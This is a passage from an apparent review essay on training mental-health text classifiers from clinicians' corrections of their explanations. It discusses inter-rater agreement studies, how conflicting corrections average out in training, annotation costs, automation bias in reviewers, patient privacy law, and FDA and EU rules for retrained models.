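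Counselling experts agreed with each other no more than the psychiatrists did. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 experts rate 18 simulated Japanese-language sessions in which one language model counselled another. The experts had no joint practice session. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales, and 0.03 for how well the counsellor handled the client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had almost nothing to judge on that scale. A 12-word post may cause the same difficulty, since two clinicians could disagree about "meds" simply because the post doesn't say what changed or when.

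Averaging over a panel raised the ICC to between 0.79 and 0.84 on the four scales, and to 0.30 on the fifth. If *r* is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of *k* raters is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The published averages match this formula's results for all 15 experts, but only nine rated a typical transcript. For nine raters, the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76 for four scales and 0.22 for the fifth. A clinic could rarely assign nine people to each explanation. Adding raters also only makes the panel's average more stable. If half the profession would keep "meds" and half would delete it, a large panel will measure that split accurately, but the developer will still have to decide what the model should do.

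### Narrower questions

Correcting a particular phrase seems a narrower and easier judgement than scoring a whole reply. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether narrower judgements raise agreement, using 300 answers to patients' questions about general medicine. Six physicians, in two groups of three, rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated single sentences (kappa about 0.90) than whole answers (0.74), but less about relevance (about 0.30, compared with 0.71). Agreement on whether the answer warned of risks was low either way. The researchers suggest that a physician can check facts against medical knowledge one sentence at a time but needs the whole answer to judge relevance. Their version of kappa assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick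 each option equally often, so agreement on correctness may look high partly because most sentences were correct.

A clinician who corrects an explanation by striking out "therapist" is judging the relevance of a single word. If physicians agree poorly about the relevance of single sentences, they are unlikely to agree better about single words. Clinicians would probably answer "Does this phrase describe a sleep problem?" more consistently than "Is this phrase relevant to depression?", because the first is closer to a question of fact.

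In *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians judged whether patients' records supported 13,290 statements, with three clinicians on each. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims written by a language model and 84.7% of whole sentences. Agreement varied more with the answer. It was 66% to 89% when the record supported the statement, so that nothing needed correcting, but only 31% to 51% when the record contradicted the statement or didn't mention it.

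The closest evidence on several clinicians correcting the same material comes from hospital medicine. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) asked two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors to choose the better of two pieces of machine-written advice, edit a machine-written list of criteria for judging such advice, and then mark one answer against each criterion as accurate or not. Agreement (kappa) on which answer was better was 0.03 for the surgeons and 0.05 for the family doctors. Agreement on the yes-or-no verdicts was 0.75 for the surgeons and 0.66 for the family doctors.

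The surgeons' agreement score of 0.03 is misleading, because they made the same choice 78% of the time. The score is low because both surgeons nearly always preferred the same model, so chance alone would have produced almost as many matches. The family doctors made the same choice only 47% of the time, and the rise in their score from 0.05 to 0.66 is better evidence that specific questions help clinicians agree.

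Editing is the step that most resembles correcting an explanation. The surgeons rejected 17% of the criteria and reworded 3%, while the family doctors rejected 6% and reworded none. The pairs worked on different cases, so the difference may be due to the cases as much as the doctors. Nagar and colleagues report how often the physicians edited the criteria, but not whether the two members of a pair made the same edits.

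No published study appears to have given several clinicians the same explanation of a mental-health label and measured how closely their corrections matched, but some studies offer less direct comparisons. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists chose between pairs of explanations on three qualities, and their agreement had kappas of 0.04, 0.18 and −0.06, where 0 means chance agreement. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), clinicians wrote separate replies to the same patient message, and the average similarity between two clinicians' replies ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, where 1 means the same content. In Bao and colleagues' 2023 study, one assessor accepted 53% of the quotations as relevant and another accepted 77%, so they must have disagreed about at least 24% of them.

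The missing study of whether clinicians agree would be fairly cheap to run. Five clinicians could each correct the same 50 explanations, and researchers could calculate kappa for every word the model had highlighted. If each clinician corrected some of the explanations again a month later, the researchers could also distinguish lasting disagreements between clinicians from inconsistency in each clinician's own corrections.

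### Two defensible corrections of one post

Suppose two clinicians review the invented post and both strike out "therapist". One also strikes out "meds" because being treated is not a symptom, while the other keeps it as a possible cause of the insomnia. Both corrections are clinically reasonable.

A tool such as XMD would record a target score of 0 for "meds" from the first clinician and 1 from the second. If *s* is the model's score for the word, training on both corrections minimises

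(s − 0)² + (s − 1)²

which is lowest at s = 0.5. The model would learn to treat "meds" as a moderately strong sign of depression, which neither clinician believes. The first wants the word to have no effect. The second thinks it makes the insomnia weaker evidence, so their view would call for a score below zero. The tool has no way to record that, and it turns "this matters" into "this points to depression". The average is therefore further from the second clinician's opinion than the first clinician's correction was.

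Assigning each post to only one clinician doesn't avoid the problem. "Meds" would then have a target score of 0 in some training posts and 1 in others, and the model would learn a score in between. If each clinician worked at a different clinic, the model might instead learn to recognise the clinic from the style of the posts and apply that clinician's rule.

A reward model treats the conflict differently. Let *d* be the score of the explanation that mentions medication minus the score of the one that doesn't. If one clinician prefers each, the training loss is

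− log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = 0. The reward model becomes indifferent, and features such as length or fluency decide which explanation wins. If two clinicians out of three prefer to leave medication out, the loss is lowest when that explanation scores 0.69 higher. A language model trained to get the highest score would then leave medication out every time, and the view of a third of the clinicians would vanish from its explanations.

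### Ways to handle disagreement

Adjudication, in which clinicians discuss a case until they agree, works when someone has made a mistake. A clinician who overlooked "nothing feels worth doing" will accept it when a colleague points it out. The annotators of the Ellie interviews raised their kappa this way by redoing about a fifth of the interviews they checked. But adjudication takes more expert time, and a kappa calculated after discussion no longer indicates what the next clinician would do alone.

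Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. They argue that one expert would have had to give up a defensible position, and that longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. They didn't try adjudication, so the argument is untested, but it is persuasive for disagreements about boundaries. Even after a long discussion, Experts A and C might still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI.

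A narrower question could have separated what a reply states from what it should state. If the form had asked "Does the reply state that it comes from an AI?", A and C would presumably have given the same answer almost every time. The developer could then decide openly, as a matter of policy, whether a reply should state it. For the invented post, a form could ask whether each highlighted phrase describes a symptom, whether the symptom is the writer's own and current, and whether the post offers another explanation for it. Both clinicians could agree that "changed my meds" is not a symptom and might explain the insomnia. The developer could then exclude the phrase from the evidence for depression and show it separately as a possible cause.

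Such a form takes longer than two clicks, and Bologna and colleagues found that rating answers sentence by sentence nearly doubled the time. Someone also has to choose the questions in advance, and a clinician whose objection doesn't fit any of them has nowhere to record it.

Developers can also keep each expert's corrections separate. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin and storing it with each of their ratings. A developer can then train a model to predict how clinicians with each approach would respond, or use graded targets like those Muscato and colleagues compared for hate speech. Strong disagreement can also be a reason to send a case to a person. A crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers.

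This keeps information that averaging loses, but it needs several clinicians for each post and many posts from each clinician. Someone must still decide whose view determines whether a screening tool flags the writer of the invented post. With a small panel, the developer may also preserve one clinician's quirks and treat them as a clinical approach.

The easiest remedy is to ask clinicians only about clear errors, such as a quotation that isn't in the post, a symptom that belongs to the writer's son, or song lyrics mistaken for speech. A developer could also collect corrections first and then use only those that every clinician made. For the invented post, the classifier would then learn to ignore "therapist", but its treatment of "meds" wouldn't change.

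Requiring unanimity discards a lot of good corrections. If each of three clinicians had an 80% chance of noticing a bad highlight, independently of the others, all three would notice it only 51% of the time. Clinicians may disagree even about errors that seem clear, given how much they disagreed in *VeriFact* about statements that the records didn't support. The rule works worst for shortcuts made of clinically meaningful words. A classifier could keep relying on "meds" indefinitely, because one clinician will usually have a good reason to keep the word.

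## What a clinic can supply, and what reviewing does to clinicians' judgement

Even if clinicians agreed on every correction, a service would still have to free them from other work to make the corrections. They would also have to notice the model's errors after seeing its answer and explanation, and several experiments suggest that they often would not.

### The price of a correction

Metzner and colleagues added 96,679 highlights to their cancer data. At one minute each, this would take 1,611 hours, about a working year for a clinician who saw no patients.

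One minute is only an assumption, and published times depend heavily on what the researchers counted. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with medical training to mark clinical terms in hospital notes and match each term to an entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 concepts. Choosing the entry took a median of six seconds, or three when the software suggested ten candidates, but this excludes the time spent finding and highlighting the term. In the study's second stage, participants spent about three hours, including some practice, on notes that contained 449 terms, or about 24 seconds per term. They presumably spent most of that time reading.

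Longer texts take more time to judge. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) found that people with legal training needed an average of 212 seconds to decide whether a statement matched a non-disclosure agreement. The table applies these times to a small and a large set of corrections. It also includes the 110 seconds that Joshi and colleagues' crowdworkers needed to mark the evidence in a short film review.

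| Time per item | Task | 1,000 items | 96,679 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | Marking medical terms in hospital notes | 7 hours | 645 hours |
| 60 seconds | Assumed | 17 hours | 1,611 hours |
| 110 seconds | Marking evidence in short film reviews | 31 hours | 2,954 hours |
| 212 seconds | Checking a statement against a contract | 59 hours | 5,693 hours |

The invented post is short enough for the lower figures to apply. Checking a reason against a full interview transcript would probably take a clinician at least as long as it took the people reading contracts.

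### How many corrections one service might make

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a publicly funded online clinic in Denmark with a screening team of nine. If each member of such a team spent half an hour a week on corrections, 46 weeks a year, the team would make 12,420 one-minute corrections a year and need almost eight years to match the cancer data. If three clinicians corrected every explanation, to allow for disagreement, the team would cover 4,140 explanations a year.

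A few hundred corrections would take the same team a week or two. That many helped in one of the film-review experiments, though small batches of highlights slightly harmed one of the cancer models. A single clinic could therefore do the work if a small, well-chosen set is enough, but not if the method needs tens of thousands of corrections.

A much larger service can collect many corrections when making them is part of the job. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a crisis line in India where counsellors could ask software to draft a WhatsApp reply, then send, edit or discard it. In seven months, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using the software, 27,778 of which were drafts they had substantially edited. That is about 130 edited drafts a day for the service, or 37 a month per counsellor. At this rate,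 the service would pass 96,679 edited drafts in about two years.

These edits took little extra work, because the counsellor had to send a reply anyway. Striking out "therapist" in a highlighted post, by contrast, doesn't help the patient that day. A clinic might therefore get more corrections by asking for them on text that clinicians already have to finish, such as a summary for the patient's record.

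The drawback is that these edits don't come with reasons. Counsellors removed a question from more than half of the edited drafts and an expression of empathy from about a third. A removed question may have been clinically wrong, come too early in the conversation, or sounded like a machine. A model trained on the edits would learn to ask fewer questions, although some of the counsellors valued the questions.

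Another way to save time is to show people only the outputs that the model probably got wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues calculated that reviewing all 2,091 of their test items would take 123 hours, while reviewing only the 237 that the model got wrong would take 14. However, the best filter they tried found only 30% of the errors.

Even a perfect filter for wrong labels would miss the cases that explanation correction is meant for, where the label is right but the reasons are wrong. The invented post is one of these cases, so the filter would never send it to a clinician.

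### What reviewers leave in place

A clinician who corrects an explanation has to remove evidence that doesn't belong and add evidence that is missing. In the second stage of their study, Levy and colleagues observed how well people do both when software has already marked up the text. Most participants were third- or fourth-year medical students, and four had graduated.

When the software marked the right words but matched them to the wrong concept, the median participant accepted the mistake 17% of the time. Ten participants accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Some participants also saw passages the software should not have marked, and they kept 33% of those marks on average.

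The effect on missing terms was larger. Among the harder terms that the software had left unmarked, the median participant with suggestions marked 58%, compared with 74% for the median participant without them. Only three people worked without suggestions, so this comparison is weak by itself. But the figure for people with suggestions also fell by an average of 12% from the first stage, when nothing was marked in advance, while it rose by 4% for the others.

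The participants did not notice the change. In a survey afterwards, everyone who had worked with suggestions thought the suggestions had made the unmarked terms easier to deal with. One participant, whose share had fallen from 63% to 37%, said they had double-checked for anything unmarked. The decline was unrelated to how accurate people had been before, so a service couldn't avoid it by choosing its best annotators. Labels that warned of low confidence made no noticeable difference.

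If the model highlighted "therapist" and "can't sleep" in the invented post but missed "nothing feels worth doing", a reviewer would, at the rates in this study, strike out "therapist" about two-thirds of the time and add the missing clause a little over half the time. When the reviewer didn't add the clause, several training methods would treat it as unimportant, with a clinician's apparent approval. Levy and colleagues warn that a model retrained on such data could become more confident in its mistakes.

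Participants who had the suggestions found slightly more terms in total, so the suggestions were not harmful overall. However, the terms they missed were the ones the software had also missed, and those are the most useful for retraining.

Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. In the contract study, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues showed people a model's prediction and its confidence, and allowed seven minutes for each statement. In all five versions of the task, people working with the model scored at least 9.5 F1 points lower than the model alone. They gave the right answer 76% to 87% of the time when the model was right, and at most 28% of the time when it was wrong.

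The gap may be a different size in mental health. The model was very good at this task, with an F1 of about 90 on the full test set, and reviewers of a weaker depression classifier would have more errors to catch and fewer good answers to spoil. The result still matters for explanation correction, because a training method treats every correction as an improvement.

Highlights did not reliably help people find the model's errors. When participants got feedback after each decision, they were right on 26.9% of those errors without highlights and 14.8% with highlights. These percentages are consistent with 7 of 26 errors and 4 of 27, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

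In a smaller follow-up, the researchers showed people only statements that the model had got wrong, and warned them of this. Their F1 was just 34.2. One of the researchers then rechecked 29 of the items and decided that the official label was wrong in 11. With those labels changed, the participants' F1 on the 29 items rose from 34.9 to 79.4. The researcher changed a label only after coming to agree with a participant's reasoning, so the new figure probably overstates how well the participants did. In mental health, many labels come from questionnaires or a writer's own statement, so when a clinician's correction seems wrong, the label may be the real error.

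### Wrong advice with a reason attached

The people in these studies were checking the software's work. In ordinary practice, clinicians are deciding what to do for a patient, and an explanation can affect their decision before they think of correcting the explanation.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this with 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios with invented patients. In 12 of the scenarios they also saw a recommendation, presented as a machine-learning model's output. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. They scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1, using the views of five specialists in psychiatric drugs.

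| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| A right recommendation | 0.384 |
| A wrong recommendation with no explanation | 0.298 |
| A wrong one, said to be based on the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| A wrong one, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| A wrong one, with four features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

Right recommendations made no significant difference. Wrong ones lowered the score, and the score was lowest when the wrong recommendation came with a list of four features of the patient's history, the format closest to an attribution. This was the only type of explanation for which the score was significantly below the clinicians' unaided score. That score was not significantly below the one for wrong recommendations with no explanation, so the list may not have done any harm itself, but it did not alert the clinicians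 to the errors.

The clinicians were also as confident when they had wrong advice with a list of features as when they had no advice, averaging 3.67 out of 5 in both cases. They rated wrong recommendations almost as helpful as right ones (3.40 and 3.52). The low unaided score is a reason for some caution, because it means practising clinicians often disagreed with the specialists who defined the right answer.

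A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested more directly whether people notice bad reasons. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one made to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw a heat map showing that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, which was not a significant improvement over seeing the biased predictions alone.

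Bad reasons are probably harder to spot in psychiatry. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, compare two explanations. If software diagnoses a collapsed lung and highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see the mistake at once. If it predicts a high risk of suicide and gives "history of suicidality" as the reason, a clinician has no objective way to check that the history is contributing to this patient's present state. The words "therapist" and "meds" are similarly hard to judge as reasons, because neither looks out of place in a post about depression.

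A clinician who is persuaded by a faulty explanation will not correct it. The developer will therefore receive corrections mostly for obvious faults, while persuasive but faulty explanations will enter the training data as approved. After several rounds of correction, the model might make few mistakes that clinicians notice but still make the ones they miss.

The most promising safeguard is to have clinicians mark the evidence before they see what the model marked. This takes longer, since they do the whole task and then compare their version with the model's. A service could use it for a random sample of cases, which would also show how much reviewers miss in the rest. Levy and colleagues suggest planting errors among the suggestions and telling people when they have accepted one. They did not test either idea.

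### What practitioners trust, and what they change

The Danish psychologists show how trust can build without much evidence. Kelly and colleagues interviewed five members of the screening team while they tried a model on invented patients. The model used questionnaire answers and background details to predict which of four treatments a person needed. It showed its uncertainty and the features that counted for and against each prediction.

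The psychologists had no data on the model's accuracy and came to trust it mainly because its predictions matched their own. "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," one explained. A later disagreement made them pause, but they still trusted the model. Kelly and colleagues caution that early agreement may lead to confirmation bias, in which people accept whatever fits their existing view.

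In one case the explanations clearly helped. An invented patient with a fear of heights had low scores on all the questionnaires, and several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The explanation listed the patient's statement that they had a phobia, which some had overlooked. They could quickly check this against the record, unlike a claim about how much a feature had mattered.

The five were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it reject anyone or make a diagnosis. One saw the benefit as not having to spend time on the "clear yeses". That is a sensible way to save time, but screeners would then give less attention to the posts where a shortcut does most harm. For example, a classifier that has learned to rely on the words "therapist" and "meds" would treat the invented post as a clear yes.

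All five also considered the lack of free text a serious limitation, because patients' own words often explain or contradict their questionnaire scores. Language models can supply that text, but a clinician then has more to read before deciding whether a stated reason is sound.

Practitioners had more influence over the design of DepressionSymp, a system that extracts signs of depression from online posts. *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani, 2026) describes two rounds of individual 90-minute workshops, the first with six practitioners and the second with eight. Each practitioner marked up five posts and compared their markings with the system's.

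The first version of the system classed social withdrawal, money problems and major life changes as "lifestyle", but the practitioners saw them as indirect signs of depression. The researchers then replaced the original five categories with ten, and the second group found the new ones clearer. The workshops took about 21 hours of practitioners' time in total. Correcting the same posts one by one would not have produced the new categories, because a reviewer can only move a phrase between existing categories.

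The workshops could not supply much training data. Alotaibi and colleagues describe expert annotation as a bottleneck. The lead researcher, who works in a computing department, labelled the posts for the first version herself and relabelled 30 posts for the second. The researchers recommend that practitioners review and correct the system's output so that it improves over time, but they have not yet tested this.

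Some practitioners noticed that the system had found symptoms they had missed, and on reflection they agreed with it. The researchers could see this change of view only because the practitioners had marked the posts before seeing the system's output. The change alone doesn't show whether the practitioners corrected an oversight or deferred to the system.

Risk was the hardest category in both rounds. The second version sometimes flagged a mention of medication as a risk when a practitioner read it as routine treatment. One practitioner would have trusted the system if it had left risk out. Others wanted it to show the sentence each warning was based on and to separate thoughts of suicide from plans and immediate intent. Another suggestion was to let clients review the summary and dispute it. Clients know things that no clinician can find in a post, such as why their therapist changed their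 medication, though they may have reasons to play down a risk.

Of the 56 counsellors on the crisis line in India who answered a survey, 98.2% found the software helpful and 80.4% thought it made them more efficient. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether clients fared better, and one of the lead researchers holds shares in digital mental-health companies. The team also interviewed 20 counsellors, more than half of whom worried about losing skills. One feared being unprepared for telephone calls, where the software would not supply a draft.

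That worry matters for a scheme that depends on expert corrections, because a counsellor who learned the work by editing drafts may come to make the same choices as the software and then see less to correct. Pham and colleagues suggest offering prompts or single suggestions instead of complete drafts, so that counsellors do more of the thinking themselves. For explanations, the equivalent might be to show clinicians the post without highlights and ask which symptoms it contains.

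### Patients' words as training data

The crisis counsellors raised concerns about confidentiality in half of the interviews. These eased when they learned that clients' data would not be used to train AI. A service that retrains its model on corrected explanations could not give that assurance, because most of the methods need the patient's text as well as the clinician's marks.

HIPAA, the main US federal law on health information privacy, allows wider use of records once a provider has de-identified them. One accepted way is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and most dates. This works less well for a therapist's notes than for a table of test results, because a detailed account of a family crisis can identify someone without naming them. Notes on the content of counselling sessions have extra protection if the therapist keeps them separate from the main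 record, and most uses of them require the patient's written authorisation.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category, which an organisation can process only on specific legal grounds, such as the patient's explicit consent or certain kinds of research. Patients can withdraw consent and, in some circumstances, have their data erased. Deleting a post from a memory of stored corrections is easy, but removing its influence from a model's weights is much harder and may mean retraining the model without it.

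Public posts like the invented one may be easy to collect, but the people who wrote them never agreed to have a clinician annotate them for signs of illness, and anyone can find the original post by searching for a distinctive phrase.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

Regulators approve medical software on the basis of tests on a particular version. Each round of corrections produces a model that nobody has tested.

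In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the manufacturer should describe the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. A plan for a depression classifier might allow retraining on clinicians' corrections every six months if the new version identifies at least as many depressed patients in a fixed test as the old one.

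A memory that changes the prompt after every correction would be much harder to fit into such a plan, because the model's behaviour could change from one patient to the next with no chance to test it in between.

In the United States, some software for clinicians is exempt from being classed as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A developer might argue that the displayed explanation meets that condition. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, however, clinicians would not be reviewing the model's actual basis for the recommendation.

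EU medical-device law requires the body that certified a device to approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a high-risk system keeps learning once on the market, changes that the provider specified and documented at the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification. Under the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. A clinic that fine-tuned a purchased model on its own corrections might therefore take on those duties.

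Testing each version could easily cost more than making the corrections. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of depressed patients. With 100 depressed patients in the test, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.07

If one patient in five is depressed, the service needs 500 patients to find 100 who are depressed. Diagnostic interviews of an hour each would take 500 hours, while a thousand one-minute corrections would take about 17. Testing the old and new versions on the same patients would compare them more precisely. The service could also reuse those patients for the next update, but if it always kept the version that scored best on them, the score would gradually become too optimistic.

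Responsibility for a corrected model is hard to assign. Suppose several clinicians strike out "meds", and the retrained model later misses a patient who wrote mainly about their medication. None of the clinicians could have foreseen that, and the developer was following their advice. An edit history like the one Cao and colleagues' system exports would at least show which corrections went into each version.

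Clinicians may also be reluctant to correct a doubtful explanation because doing so creates a written record that they disagreed with the system. If the patient later comes to harm, that record could count against them, whereas a clinician who had approved the explanation could say they had followed the tool. McCradden and colleagues point out that some clinicians may worry about liability if they go against an algorithm's recommendation, and that this pressure could grow if such tools become standard practice.
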